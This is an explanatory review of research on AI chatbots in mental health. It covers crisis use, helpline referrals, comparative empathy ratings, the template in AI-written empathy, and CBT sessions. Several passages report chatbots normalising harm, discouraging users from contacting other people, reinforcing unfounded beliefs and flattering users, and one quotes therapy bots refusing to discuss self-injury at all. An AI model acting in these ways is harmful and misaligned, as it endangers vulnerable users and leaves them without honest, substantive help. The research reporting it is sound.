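Users don't seem to want only soothing replies. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of seven qualities in a supportive AI from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, averaging 4.46. Respectful pushback scored 4.21, and emotional warmth came last at 3.99. That score still means people considered warmth very important, and 97.5% of them had already experienced it, so they may have taken it for granted. People who rate honesty highly in a survey may still choose the more flattering of two replies when they are upset.

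### When users had recently considered suicide

About half of the 202 participants had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, including passive wishes not to wake up. They reported about the same benefits from AI as everyone else, but more drawbacks. They relied on it more, felt more attached to it, judged themselves more harshly for using it and were more likely to describe harmful or destabilising experiences.

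The widest gap, slightly more than half a standard deviation, was in what Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating behaviour. This covers a chatbot encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. Of all participants, 54.0% had encountered at least one of these, even if only rarely. Among people with active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% had, compared with 44.1% of those without. Of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year, 19 had.

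Frequency of AI use doesn't explain this pattern, because it had no detectable link with exposure to such behaviour. People in greater danger may give a chatbot more chances to respond badly, since it can normalise an urge to self-harm only if the user mentions one. Severe distress may also affect how people remember or interpret a reply. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations or show whether the chatbots made anyone worse.

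Although 54.0% of participants had encountered harm-facilitating behaviour, only 3.0% said their conversations were often or very often harmful. The figures differ partly because a single incident counted towards the 54.0%. Some users may also have welcomed such replies, since the most common of the three behaviours, which 46.0% had experienced, was reinforcing an unfounded belief. High satisfaction, such as the 79% that Ajmani and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence of safety.

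The researchers also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could reply to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three replies offered crisis resources or a connection to a human, and the other three kept the conversation going or asked questions before suggesting help. The highest-ranked reply overall acknowledged what the person had said and then gave standard crisis resources. Participants were split over connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

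To compare groups, the researchers subtracted the average rank of the three resource replies from that of the three conversational ones. Scores can range from −3 to +3, with positive numbers meaning a preference for resources. The score was +1.30 for people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those with any, and +0.07 for people with at least two signs of high risk. The people at highest risk thus had almost no overall preference between the two approaches. However, they were ranking replies to an imaginary case, and the replies people prefer in a crisis may not be the ones that keep them safe.

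### What happened after a helpline referral

None of the 53 respondents in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after talking to the chatbot, even when it kept suggesting one. One respondent became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep.

The result is weak evidence about how well helplines work. The paper cites earlier research that found they reduce immediate risk for people who call. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and only three said they were often or always likely to. People who are comfortable calling a helpline may do that first, and so never appear in a study of chatbot users.

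In the larger survey, Varadarajan and colleagues also found no detectable link between receiving a chatbot's suggestion of professional or crisis support and contacting a professional. The estimated odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 would mean no association, with an uncertainty range of 0.66 to 1.86, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. Chatbots had made such suggestions to 89.1% of participants, and most of those people thought the chatbots should.

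Tone may be part of the problem. One teenager told Ramirez and colleagues that AI felt "more personable than the 988 helpline", the US suicide and crisis line. A Reddit user quoted by Huang and colleagues had been crying to an AI character when it switched to a standard crisis message, which felt impersonal and made things worse. Another teenager complained that AI systems built for therapy refused to discuss self-injury at all. These people wanted to keep talking, and a referral can feel like a rejection. That may be why participants preferred a reply that acknowledged the person's distress before giving the number.

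### A bridge to people, or a replacement for them

Ajmani and colleagues propose that a chatbot should act as a bridge to other people. They borrow from the stages of change model, in which people move from recognising a problem (contemplation) through getting ready (preparation) to acting on it (action). In their view, someone who opens a chatbot in a crisis already wants help but may not be ready to call anyone. Giving them a phone number assumes they have reached the action stage.

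In a "bridge conversation", the chatbot would instead help the person prepare to talk to someone. It might ask who has been kind about such things before, or whether they could see somebody tomorrow. It could then help them work out what to say and practise it. If they aren't ready to talk to anyone, it could suggest a way to calm down first. Ajmani and colleagues accept that this may not be suitable when someone is in immediate danger, and that developers would need to determine when it is suitable.

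The study's main evidence is that 60% of respondents took a recommended step after the conversation, but this figure combines different outcomes. Some 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, such as a breathing exercise, which falls under the preparation stage in the study's own classification. Another 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, so about 20 of the 53 people moved on to human help. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway. One respondent, who already had a therapist, called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had helped them through the night until they could phone that therapist.

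Varadarajan and colleagues found that when chatbots suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer, participants had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. These suggestions were also more closely linked to contacting a professional than suggestions to seek professional help were. This is some independent support for Ajmani and colleagues' explanation, but the results could also arise because users who mention a close friend give the chatbot a name to suggest and also have someone to call. A trial that randomly assigned people to a standard referral or a bridge conversation could distinguish between the two explanations.

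The experts worried that such a convenient listener would replace people. The leader of the OCD group argued that human connection is worthwhile partly because it is harder than turning to ChatGPT. Half of Volpato's participants worried about flattery, dependence or isolation, and 11 of the 24 wanted AI to work more closely with human support. In the larger survey, 56% of people in care and 81% of those without care said AI substituted for some support they would otherwise have sought. AI was the only source of mental health support for 16.3%, and 70% of that group had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. The chatbot may have replaced other support, or they may have had no other support.

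One participant in twice-weekly therapy sorted out their thoughts with an AI chatbot before sessions so that they reached the main problem sooner, but also found it hard to stop using the chatbot. Help with a difficult conversation doesn't always bring people closer. One of Ajmani's respondents used ChatGPT to decide on and write a message ending a friendship that was making them worse.

Talking to people can also be difficult in ways that do not help the person in crisis. One respondent was in distress over their LGBTQ+ identity, had not come out and lived among people they described as homophobic. A chatbot that urged them to confide in their family could have put them at risk. Another person, in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, avoided telling professionals about their distress because a hospital stay would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's. Someone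 would have to arrange his care before that person could safely accept help.

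## ChatGPT's replies rated against those of crisis responders

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared ChatGPT's written replies with those of ordinary people and of volunteers who answer a crisis line. Raters found ChatGPT's replies more compassionate in all four experiments, which had 556 raters in total.

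### The four experiments

The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. They asked ChatGPT five times for an appropriate empathetic reply to each account and used everything it wrote. The model was a preview version of GPT-4 from January 2024.

For the first two experiments, ten people from an online recruitment site wrote a compassionate reply to every account. Seven graduate students and research assistants ranked these writers, and the researchers kept the replies of the five ranked highest. This favoured the human replies, because the researchers did not remove ChatGPT's weaker ones. For the last two experiments, the human replies came from five volunteers at Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which trains people to help callers in a psychological crisis.

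The raters were other adults in Canada and the United States. For each account, they read one human reply and one from ChatGPT. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected the writer's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was, which counted against it. The compassion score is the average of the three ratings. The raters then picked the reply that dealt better with the account.

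| Experiment | Human writers | Did raters know who wrote each reply? | ChatGPT's lead in compassion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected amateurs | No | 0.58 |
| 2 | Selected amateurs | No | 0.65 |
| 2 | Selected amateurs | Yes | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | No | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | Yes | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis responders | Yes | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, ChatGPT averaged 4.08 and the amateurs 3.50. In all four experiments, ChatGPT's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

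Telling raters who wrote each reply reduced ChatGPT's lead but didn't remove it. Raters who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's reply to the crisis responder's in 74% of pairs on average, compared with 62% for raters who knew. Because both replies were labeled, the raters who knew may have marked ChatGPT down, marked the human up, or done both. Separating these effects requires experiments that put false labels on replies.

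In a direct comparison of the two human groups, raters found the crisis responders' replies no more compassionate than the amateurs' and had no preference between them. Training may add little to the warmth of a short written message, or these volunteers' skills may not show up in one. They work by telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice, leave a silence or ask what happened next. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4's written replies sounded more compassionate than the crisis responders', but weak evidence about which would do better on a call.

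### What the advantage means for two replies picked at random

Many other researchers have found the same thing. In *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments comparing empathy from AI and from people. Inzlicht is an author of both this review and the Toronto experiments. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes in the accompanying meta-analysis favoured AI, with a pooled effect of 0.54 standard deviations.

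A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. Suppose that ratings of human and AI replies both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the AI average is d standard deviations higher. If you draw one reply of each kind at random, the chance that the AI reply has the higher rating is

P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The √2 is there because both replies vary, which makes the difference between them more variable than either alone. For d = 0.54, P is about 65%. The human reply would therefore win about one time in three, so a person who gets a better reply from a friend than from ChatGPT is no great exception.

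The advantage looks larger in medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other staff. In 13 of them, the chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. The pooled effect, from the 13 studies with usable data, was 0.87, which by the same formula gives the chatbot a 73% chance of being rated more empathetic than the human.

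The results behind that average ranged from GPT-4 beating patient relations officers by 2.08 standard deviations at answering complaints to dermatologists beating ChatGPT-3.5 by 0.99. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between studies. Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. Fourteen of the 15 used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question. The one study with a validated scale found a lead of 0.15, the smallest among the studies that favoured the chatbot, but it used only four patient emails.

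Some of the human replies used for comparison were also weak. In the best-known of these studies, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took doctors' answers from a Reddit forum where they reply to strangers for free. Health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic but only 4.6% of the doctors'. Doctors who answer a medical question in two lines between other tasks may not be trying to comfort anyone.

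All 15 studies came out in 2023 or 2024, and most tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Researchers have tested few newer models. In *Mind Companion* (2026), ten licensed therapists or psychiatrists and one psychology graduate student blindly compared replies by GPT-5.2 with what a human therapist had originally said. They gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 for overall therapeutic quality and the therapist 3.52. So the advantage has not gone away with newer models, but ratings from eleven people can't show whether it has grown. The therapist's replies were also taken out of context, and a remark that looks flat by itself may have had a purpose later in the session.

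### Replies to someone facing verbal abuse

Every rater in the medical studies judged replies written to someone else. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) tried to get closer to the perspective of the person who needs support. They chose six abusive comments from social media, three mild, such as "You are a loser", and three severe, such as "You deserve to die".

The researchers first collected 3,652 replies. Each of 604 laypeople imagined that a friend had received one of the comments and wrote advice. Each of 216 mental health professionals, with nearly 15 years of experience on average, wrote to an imagined patient about each of three comments. The remaining 2,400 replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Pixtral 12B, all current models in 2024.

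The researchers then had GPT-4o score all the replies from 1 to 7 for perspective-taking, emotional validation and action orientation (support for doing something about the problem). The models averaged 5.86 for perspective-taking, the professionals 2.64 and the laypeople 2.33. These scores deserve some suspicion because GPT-4o was grading its own replies too and may give higher scores to prose like its own.

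In the second study, 431 people rated the replies. Each participant imagined being the target of one comment and asking for help, then read three replies, one by GPT-4o, one by a professional and one by a layperson. For perspective-taking, they gave GPT-4o 4.95, the professionals 4.23 and the laypeople 4.11. GPT-4o's lead over the professionals was less than one point, compared with more than three when GPT-4o was the judge.

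GPT-4o's lead was still substantial, and it was larger on other questions. Participants rated how heard they felt at an average of 5.43 after GPT-4o's replies, 4.39 after the laypeople's and 4.15 after the professionals'. When they saw all three replies side by side, 68% chose GPT-4o's, compared with the third expected by chance. For the severe comments, 81% chose GPT-4o's. Results were similar among the 239 participants who had themselves been harassed online.

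Professionals did no better than laypeople at making participants feel heard or able to cope, and their replies came across as less validating (4.07 against 4.38). Bergner and colleagues suggest that professional norms may favour problem-solving over explicit validation. The format may also have contributed, because participants could not respond to the replies. One professional wrote, "Let us process together how this comment has made you feel", which would be a useful invitation in a therapy session.

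The study's ratings can also miss the quality of the advice. Participants felt more able to cope after reading GPT-4o's replies, but the scale included items such as whether the reply helped them make a plan. The AI replies listed 5.6 coping strategies on average and the human ones 1.3. Many of the AI suggestions involved engaging with the problem, for instance by reporting the harasser or answering back, while people more often advised ignoring or blocking the harasser. In one published example, GPT-4o drafted a courteous message to the author of a severe comment, ending "Wishing you kindness and understanding", which some harassers would enjoy receiving. Nobody in the study sent anything, so it did not test whether the plans that made people feel capable were good ones.

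### Does length, consistency, fatigue or attention explain it?

Longer replies may look more caring just because they are longer. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, a reply's length predicted how compassionate people found it. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study of questions about breast reconstruction in which ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than those of surgeons and other clinicians, but its brief answers were not clearly better.

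Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Gueorguieva and colleagues had people with a background in psychology answer Reddit posts. These replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, while Llama 3.1's averaged 147. Readers still rated the human replies lower for empathy, at 3.71, compared with 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.14 for Llama. The AI advantage also remained when Bergner and colleagues adjusted their results for length.

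Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, attributes the advantage to averaging. He compares it to a crowd guessing an animal's weight at a livestock fair, where the average guess is better than most individual ones because the errors cancel out. A language model has learned from an enormous number of people consoling each other, which he told the Association for Psychological Science "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses" (*Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*). If he is right, a chatbot should rarely write a terrible reply, and a few careless or blunt people should lower the human average.

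Human replies do vary more than AI replies. GPT-4o's scores for perspective-taking had a standard deviation of 1.56 for the professionals and 0.38 for the models. But a few bad replies can't explain the whole gap in ratings. Ovsyannikova and colleagues excluded the weaker half of their amateur writers, and Bergner and colleagues showed participants replies typical of each group. Typical AI replies still received higher ratings than typical human ones. Thornton's account is consistent with this if averaging also improves on the typical human reply, but then it predicts little more than that the model writes well. Gueorguieva and colleagues look for a more specific cause in the rhetorical moves in AI replies and their order.

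The Toronto researchers stress fatigue most as an explanation. "AI doesn't get tired," Ovsyannikova, who has volunteered on a crisis line herself, says in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*. Fatigue surely matters at the end of a night shift, but it explains very little in these experiments, where the Toronto writers produced ten replies each, Bergner's professionals three and her laypeople one. If anything, the experiments leave out a real advantage of chatbots, because the people writing replies were still fresh.

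Ovsyannikova also credits ChatGPT with picking up on fine details. The fourth experiment offers a partial check, because its 58 raters also scored how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. ChatGPT's lead was widest for caring (3.24 against 2.69) and narrower for understanding (3.23 against 2.99), which covered paraphrasing the account and asking about it. If close attention were the main reason for the lead, the gap should have been widest for understanding. The three ratings together explained only part of ChatGPT's lead in compassion. They also came from the same people in one sitting, so someone who liked a reply may have rated it higher on everything. The validation items included agreeing with the writer, so a reply could have gained marks by endorsing one side of a story.

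In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to support a language model that was playing someone with a personal or workplace problem. Across 2,904 conversations, participants reported feeling empathy but regularly failed to put it into words. Personalised feedback from an AI coach made them noticeably better at expressing it. Many people who feel sorry for a friend type something like "that sucks, hope you're ok". A rater sees only the text, so a poor score for a human reply doesn't mean that its writer didn't care.

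### When the reader is also the person with the problem

Other studies from 2026 suggest that AI replies do well with recipients too. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies, with 1,233 participants, that compared messages from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages written by people. The messages responded to everyday situations, such as missing out on a promotion. Participants found the AI messages more supportive when the situation involved anger or fear, but for sadness the two worked equally well.

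Adding or removing a sentence of validation made no difference to how helpful the messages were. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a next step, made them more helpful, whoever wrote them. This fits the abuse study, where GPT-4o's widest lead in participants' ratings of the replies themselves was for action orientation. It may also help explain the result for sadness, because there is often no next step to suggest to someone whose father has died.

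Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) went further in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* by including participants' real troubles. In three of the four studies, people imagined themselves in a situation, chose to hear from a human or an AI, and rated the reply they got. One of these studies reused the Toronto replies, including those of the crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described something from their own lives and received a reply written for them. Participants usually chose the human but rated the AI replies, which were mostly from GPT-4o, higher. However, people who pick the AI may already like it, which would raise its scores.

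People may also judge a chatbot against what they expected of it. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) had participants talk about real incidents, such as someone being rude to them, with a human or an AI supporter. Participants expected less empathy from the AI, and it exceeded their expectations by more than the human supporters did, which made its support seem more effective. Low expectations could well inflate ratings from people who know they are talking to a chatbot, and that part of the advantage should shrink as users come to expect warm replies. They can't explain the Toronto results from raters who didn't know the source.

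### What a stranger's message leaves out

The human in nearly all these comparisons is a stranger who writes once. A friend may write a clumsier message but know that you always say you're fine when you aren't, or that your last job ended the same way. In two of the medical studies, the staff were replying to their own patients and could see their records. The dermatologists in one outscored ChatGPT-3.5, while in the other GPT-4 led by 0.48 standard deviations, not much more than half the pooled figure. Two studies aren't enough to be sure, especially when one used an older model, but both suggest that AI's advantage is smaller when the human knows the person.

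A friend can also do something about the problem. Sarah Walker of Durham University, a co-author of the Manchester-led studies, notes that a chatbot can do no more than suggest a walk, but with people, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it". A rater comparing two paragraphs cannot give credit for this help.

Higher empathy scores don't guarantee that people feel better over time. Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot* reports on a study in which repeatedly texting with a human stranger reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy. Participants themselves showed less empathy when they wrote to the chatbot, and the researchers suggest that lonely people may need to give empathy as well as receive it.

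## The template in AI-written empathy

Readers usually rate a chatbot's sympathetic message above a person's. In April 2026, Gueorguieva and colleagues reported that language models write most of these messages to the same template and that readers seem to like it, which they suggest explains the ratings. They compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, all written in response to Reddit posts by people who wanted support.

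### Ten tactics

The researchers found this plan by labelling the phrases in each reply with their ten tactics.

| Tactic | What the writer does | Letter in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | Expresses a feeling or reaction, such as "I'm so sorry" | X |
| Validation | Treats the reader's feelings as normal or understandable | V |
| Empowerment | Praises the reader's strength or ability | E |
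| Paraphrasing | Restates what the reader wrote | P |
| Reappraisal | Offers another way to see the situation | R |
| Information | Gives facts or names a resource | I |
| Advice | Suggests something to do | A |
| Self-disclosure | Describes the writer's own experience | none |
| Assistance | Offers the writer's own help | none |
| Questioning | Asks about the reader's situation or feelings | none |

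For the first study, the researchers chose 101 posts about romantic relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel and mental health. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, each imagining they were a close friend of the poster. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered all 101 posts. Three people worked out the labels together on 100 replies, and one of them labelled the rest.

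The second study used 1,000 posts from seven Reddit forums and newer versions of the same models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. The human replies were the highest-voted comments under each post, provided they had at least 100 words. Labelling almost 4,000 replies by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, do it.

In the first study, individual human and AI replies were about equally varied. Human replies contained 5.49 different tactics on average, and GPT-4 Turbo's contained 5.50. Across many replies, however, the AI ones varied less because the models repeatedly used the same tactics. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the post every time and gave advice, information and validation in at least 90% of its replies.

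### The opening, letter by letter

Once every phrase has a letter, a reply becomes a short string such as PVAI. If a writer gives three pieces of advice in a row, they count as a single A. The researchers could then search the strings with regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to find patterns in text. They found that most AI replies begin like this:

^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+

The ^ marks the start of the reply. X? means an emotional expression may come first. [PV]+ means one or more steps of paraphrasing or validation, in any order. [XE]? allows one emotional expression or piece of encouragement next, and [AIP]+ means one or more steps of advice, information or paraphrasing.

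Suppose someone writes that they have just failed their driving test for the third time. A chatbot might reply:

| Text of the reply | Letter | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry to hear that. | X | X? |
| You practised for months and it still went wrong. | P | [PV]+ |
| Anyone would be disappointed. | V | [PV]+ |
| You've shown real determination. | E | [XE]? |
| Ask your instructor to go through the mistakes with you. | A | [AIP]+ |
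| Nerves can make simple manoeuvres harder. | I | [AIP]+ |
| One bad morning doesn't make you a bad driver. | R | after the pattern ends |

The string is XPVEAIR, and the opening pattern covers its first six letters.

A reply can fit the opening and be much less formulaic than this one. "That's hard. You've only just moved there" fits because it is a validation followed by a paraphrase. A single sentence can also fit, because the coding guide splits phrases like "It's understandable that you're furious" into a validation ("It's understandable that") and a paraphrase ("you're furious"). In the first study, 61% of the human replies also fitted the opening.

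### Replies matched and text covered

Gueorguieva and colleagues report two percentages for each pattern. The first is the share of all replies that fit the pattern. The second is the share of a fitting reply that the pattern covers, counted in tactics rather than words. The driving-test reply fits the opening, so it counts as one match toward the first percentage. The opening covers six of the reply's seven letters, or 86%, which is the second kind of percentage.

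A very short pattern would match almost every reply but cover little of each, while a very long one might cover all of one reply and match no others. The researchers looked for patterns that did well on both counts, using their own reading of the data and a computer search that scored candidates by the harmonic mean:

H = 2aw / (a + w)

Here a is the share of replies that the pattern matches, and w is the average share of each matched reply that it covers. H is low if either is low. For GPT-4 Turbo, the opening matches 88% of replies and covers an average of 50% of each, so H is 0.64. The full template matches fewer replies (83%) but covers an average of 85% of each, which raises H to 0.84.

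The full template adds four more groups to the opening:

^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+

A shorter reply also counts if it ends neatly after one of the earlier groups, as the driving-test reply does after [VXER]+.

| Writer | Replies that fit the opening | Replies that fit the full template | Share of a fitting reply that the full template covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Study 1* | | | |
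| People with a psychology background | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| *Study 2* | | | |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

After the opening, the full template lets a writer use seven of the ten tactics in any order, because [AIP] and [VXER] together contain those seven and the groups alternate. A reply with the right opening fails to fit only if the writer asks a question, tells a personal story or offers help before the template ends. If the driving-test reply ended with "How are you feeling about it now?", it would still fit the opening but not the full template.

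So a reply fits the template if it has a conventional opening and avoids three tactics. In the first study, about a third of the human replies with the opening went on to use one of those tactics, compared with about one in twenty of GPT-4 Turbo's. Most Reddit comments lacked the opening. Many of them probably began with the commenter's own story, since 68% of the comments included one somewhere. But personal stories can't fully explain why so few comments fit the template, because 32% had no story and only 6% fit.

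### Questions, stories and offers of help

In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 5.9% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 10.9% and Qwen2.5 in 0.9%. Offers of help were just as rare, even counting remarks like "I'm here if you want to talk." None of the models' replies described a personal experience, while 17.2% of the human replies did.

The lack of personal stories is easy to defend, because a chatbot that claimed to have failed its driving test would be lying. Leaving them out may also help the user feel heard. Gueorguieva and colleagues treat self-disclosure as a way to show understanding, but Kumar and colleagues list turning the conversation towards oneself among the things that stop people feeling heard. Both can be right, because "I failed twice too, and I dreaded telling my dad" may comfort someone if the writer then returns to that person's situation, but not if three paragraphs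 about the dad follow.

A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, but it may give advice without asking any. In one published example, GPT-4 Turbo replied to a person whose rage while playing a video game had led to self-harm. The reply opens with "I'm really sorry to hear that", restates the problem and calls the self-harm concerning. It then gives six numbered suggestions, from limiting playing time to seeing a therapist. The suggestions are sensible, but the reply never asks how the person had hurt themselves or whether they were safe.

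A question could have looked like a way of avoiding the problem, because nobody was going to answer it. But nobody was going to answer the human writers either, and they used a broader range of tactics, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues.

### How far the finding reaches

The researchers derived the template from the replies in the first study, so it was bound to fit those well. The second study is a fairer test, and the template still matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies there, which is good evidence that the fit isn't an accident of the first sample. However, all six models are now old, and Qwen's share fell from 90% to 60% between versions, so a developer's next model may use the template less often.

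The models also gave less advice in the second study, where GPT-4o advised in 55% of its replies, compared with 96% for GPT-4 Turbo in the first. The newer models may give less advice in general, but the posts were also different. Several came from forums where people confess or vent, so the models may have been adapting to what posters wanted.

People and models had different instructions. The models had to write as a "peer supporter" in 100 to 150 words, a limit they often exceeded. The human writers in the first study wrote as close friends and had no length limit. Nobody asked the Reddit commenters for empathy. A length limit may make replies more alike. The standard deviation in length was 8 words for GPT-4o's replies and 99 for the Reddit comments.

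A bigger difficulty is that a model with one fixed instruction is in some ways a single writer, whereas the second study compared the models with comments from all over Reddit. People differ, so a thousand comments will vary even if every commenter has fixed habits. A hundred replies by the same counsellor might look quite uniform, but the study reports the human results only for whole groups. Still, separate companies developed the three families of models, and all three produced much the same plan.

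The labels are also imperfect. When two people labelled the same reply in the first study, it took 3.7 changes on average to turn one person's string into the other's, and the strings were about 10.6 letters long. In the second study, Claude's labels agreed with the human ones fairly well for advice (0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) but poorly for reappraisal (0.45). Some of these errors could change whether a reply fits the template, but others don't matter because the template treats neighbouring tactics, such as reappraisal and empowerment, alike.

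The study doesn't show that the template causes the high ratings. AI replies follow it more often and readers like them more, but they also differ from human replies in other ways, such as polish. In the first study, 40% of the human replies fitted the template too, so a useful check would be to compare readers' ratings of those with their ratings of the other 60%.

### Is a formula shallow?

A message can follow a formula without being shallow. Most letters of condolence say similar things in a similar order, and bereaved people still keep them. A paraphrase also has to be different each time, because it refers to what a particular person wrote. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the template without calling it bad, and they say the replies aren't like an automated voicemail message.

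People who learn how to support others also learn a formula. The writers with a psychology background matched the template far more often than the Reddit commenters did, and their training may be one reason. A few may also have secretly used AI, which the researchers couldn't rule out. Kumar and colleagues based their coaching on research into what makes people feel heard. It recommends validating emotions, showing understanding and encouraging the person to say more, and warns against dismissing feelings and giving unsolicited advice.

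By that standard, the template starts well, with validation and a paraphrase that shows understanding. It then moves to advice, where a good listener would encourage the person to go on. Whether the advice is unwelcome depends on the post, since many people write to Reddit for advice. The Manchester-led studies found that specific suggestions made supportive messages more helpful, so advice isn't always a mistake.

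Giving advice too early is a more serious fault. A chatbot could tell the woman whose sister missed her birthday dinner that this must have hurt, and suggest that she calmly explain her feelings to her sister. That advice is reasonable for almost anyone in her position, but it would be the same whether the sister had forgotten, was working a night shift or was still angry about something the woman had said in June. A friend might learn the reason by first asking, "Has she been all right lately?"

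A rater who reads only one or a few of a model's replies can't know that it would have written to a grieving widower in the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect regular users to notice the sameness after a while, but they didn't test this, and a chatbot that remembers a user's preferences might move away from the template. They also worry that people will come to expect the template from each other, and that a model that affirms everyone in the same way will affirm people who are wrong.

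Variety doesn't always make human messages better. Of the 16,975 messages from Kumar's participants, 97.5% had unique wording, but 22% did something that empathy researchers advise against, such as telling a person to move on. Participants who got feedback from the AI coach did more to encourage their partner to talk (by 0.59 standard deviations) and gave less advice (by 0.57) than participants without feedback. A model can therefore teach people to ask more questions and give less advice, even if models often do the opposite in their own replies.

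### What people with a diagnosis find superficial

Single replies can't show whether a chatbot finds out more as a conversation goes on. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK for about an hour each. All had a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used a chatbot for their mental health, in most cases ChatGPT. The researchers excluded people with conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

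Several participants found the chatbot helpful but shallow. One woman called talking to it "a superficial kind of ephemeral moment", and contrasted it with a therapist who gets to know you over time and is "putting pieces of things together". Another participant pointed out that a therapist can come back to a subject when the time is right. If you change the subject when your father comes up, a good therapist may let it go and ask again in three weeks, while a chatbot may never return to it unless you do.

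One man noted that professionals start with a questionnaire to find out how bad a mental health problem is, whereas ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind". A woman said she never came away feeling more positive, only neutral, because the chatbot gave her information and left it to her to change how she felt.

Participants also described conversations that don't fit this pattern. ChatGPT asked one man who was worried about work whether he had spoken to anyone else, and later whether he could talk to his manager. So chatbots do ask follow-up questions when the user can reply, and *When Chatbots Accommodate* also found this for GPT-4.1. Another man preferred ChatGPT to his therapist, whom he compared to a cold fish. A therapist can only follow up on what a client has revealed, and one participant said he had held things back from his therapist that he felt free to tell ChatGPT.

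Most participants compared a chatbot they opened whenever they liked with a course of therapy, which gives a therapist many hours to connect what a client says. Part of what they found lacking in the chatbot may therefore have been memory rather than skill in asking questions. Some valued ChatGPT's ability to remember earlier conversations, though one wanted to choose what it remembered.

The participants said they would want a human in a serious crisis, but most were imagining one. The people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI during a real crisis. Someone who sincerely plans to phone a doctor may still open ChatGPT if the crisis comes at three in the morning.

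Purohit and Heuer also warn that users can analyze their thoughts for too long. Many participants used a chatbot to take their anxious thoughts apart, which resembles an exercise in therapy. But the user, rather than a therapist, decides when to stop, so someone who already overthinks may keep going long after it has stopped helping.

### Chatbots and therapists on the same scale

Other researchers have rated chatbots as they would rate a trainee therapist. They mostly use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts, because it has a clear structure and an established scale for scoring a session.

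Psychiatric News (2025) describes a study by Acevedo and colleagues in which an actor played the same patient in two 45-minute sessions, one with a psychiatrist experienced in CBT and one with ChatGPT-3.5. The psychiatrist typed in a chat window, without sound or video. Seventy-five mental health professionals read the transcripts without knowing that one came from an AI. Of these, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skillful, and 16% rated ChatGPT that way. The matched setting makes the comparison fair, but it involved only one psychiatrist and a model that is now very old.

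In August 2026, news reports said that chatbots could hold a basic therapy session but struggled to adapt to the person. The reports were based on *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues. According to *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), 65 university students with mild or moderate problems, such as perfectionism or a fear of giving presentations, each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to deliver CBT. A second model in the background tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move through four stages: getting acquainted, understanding the problem, working on it and finishing.

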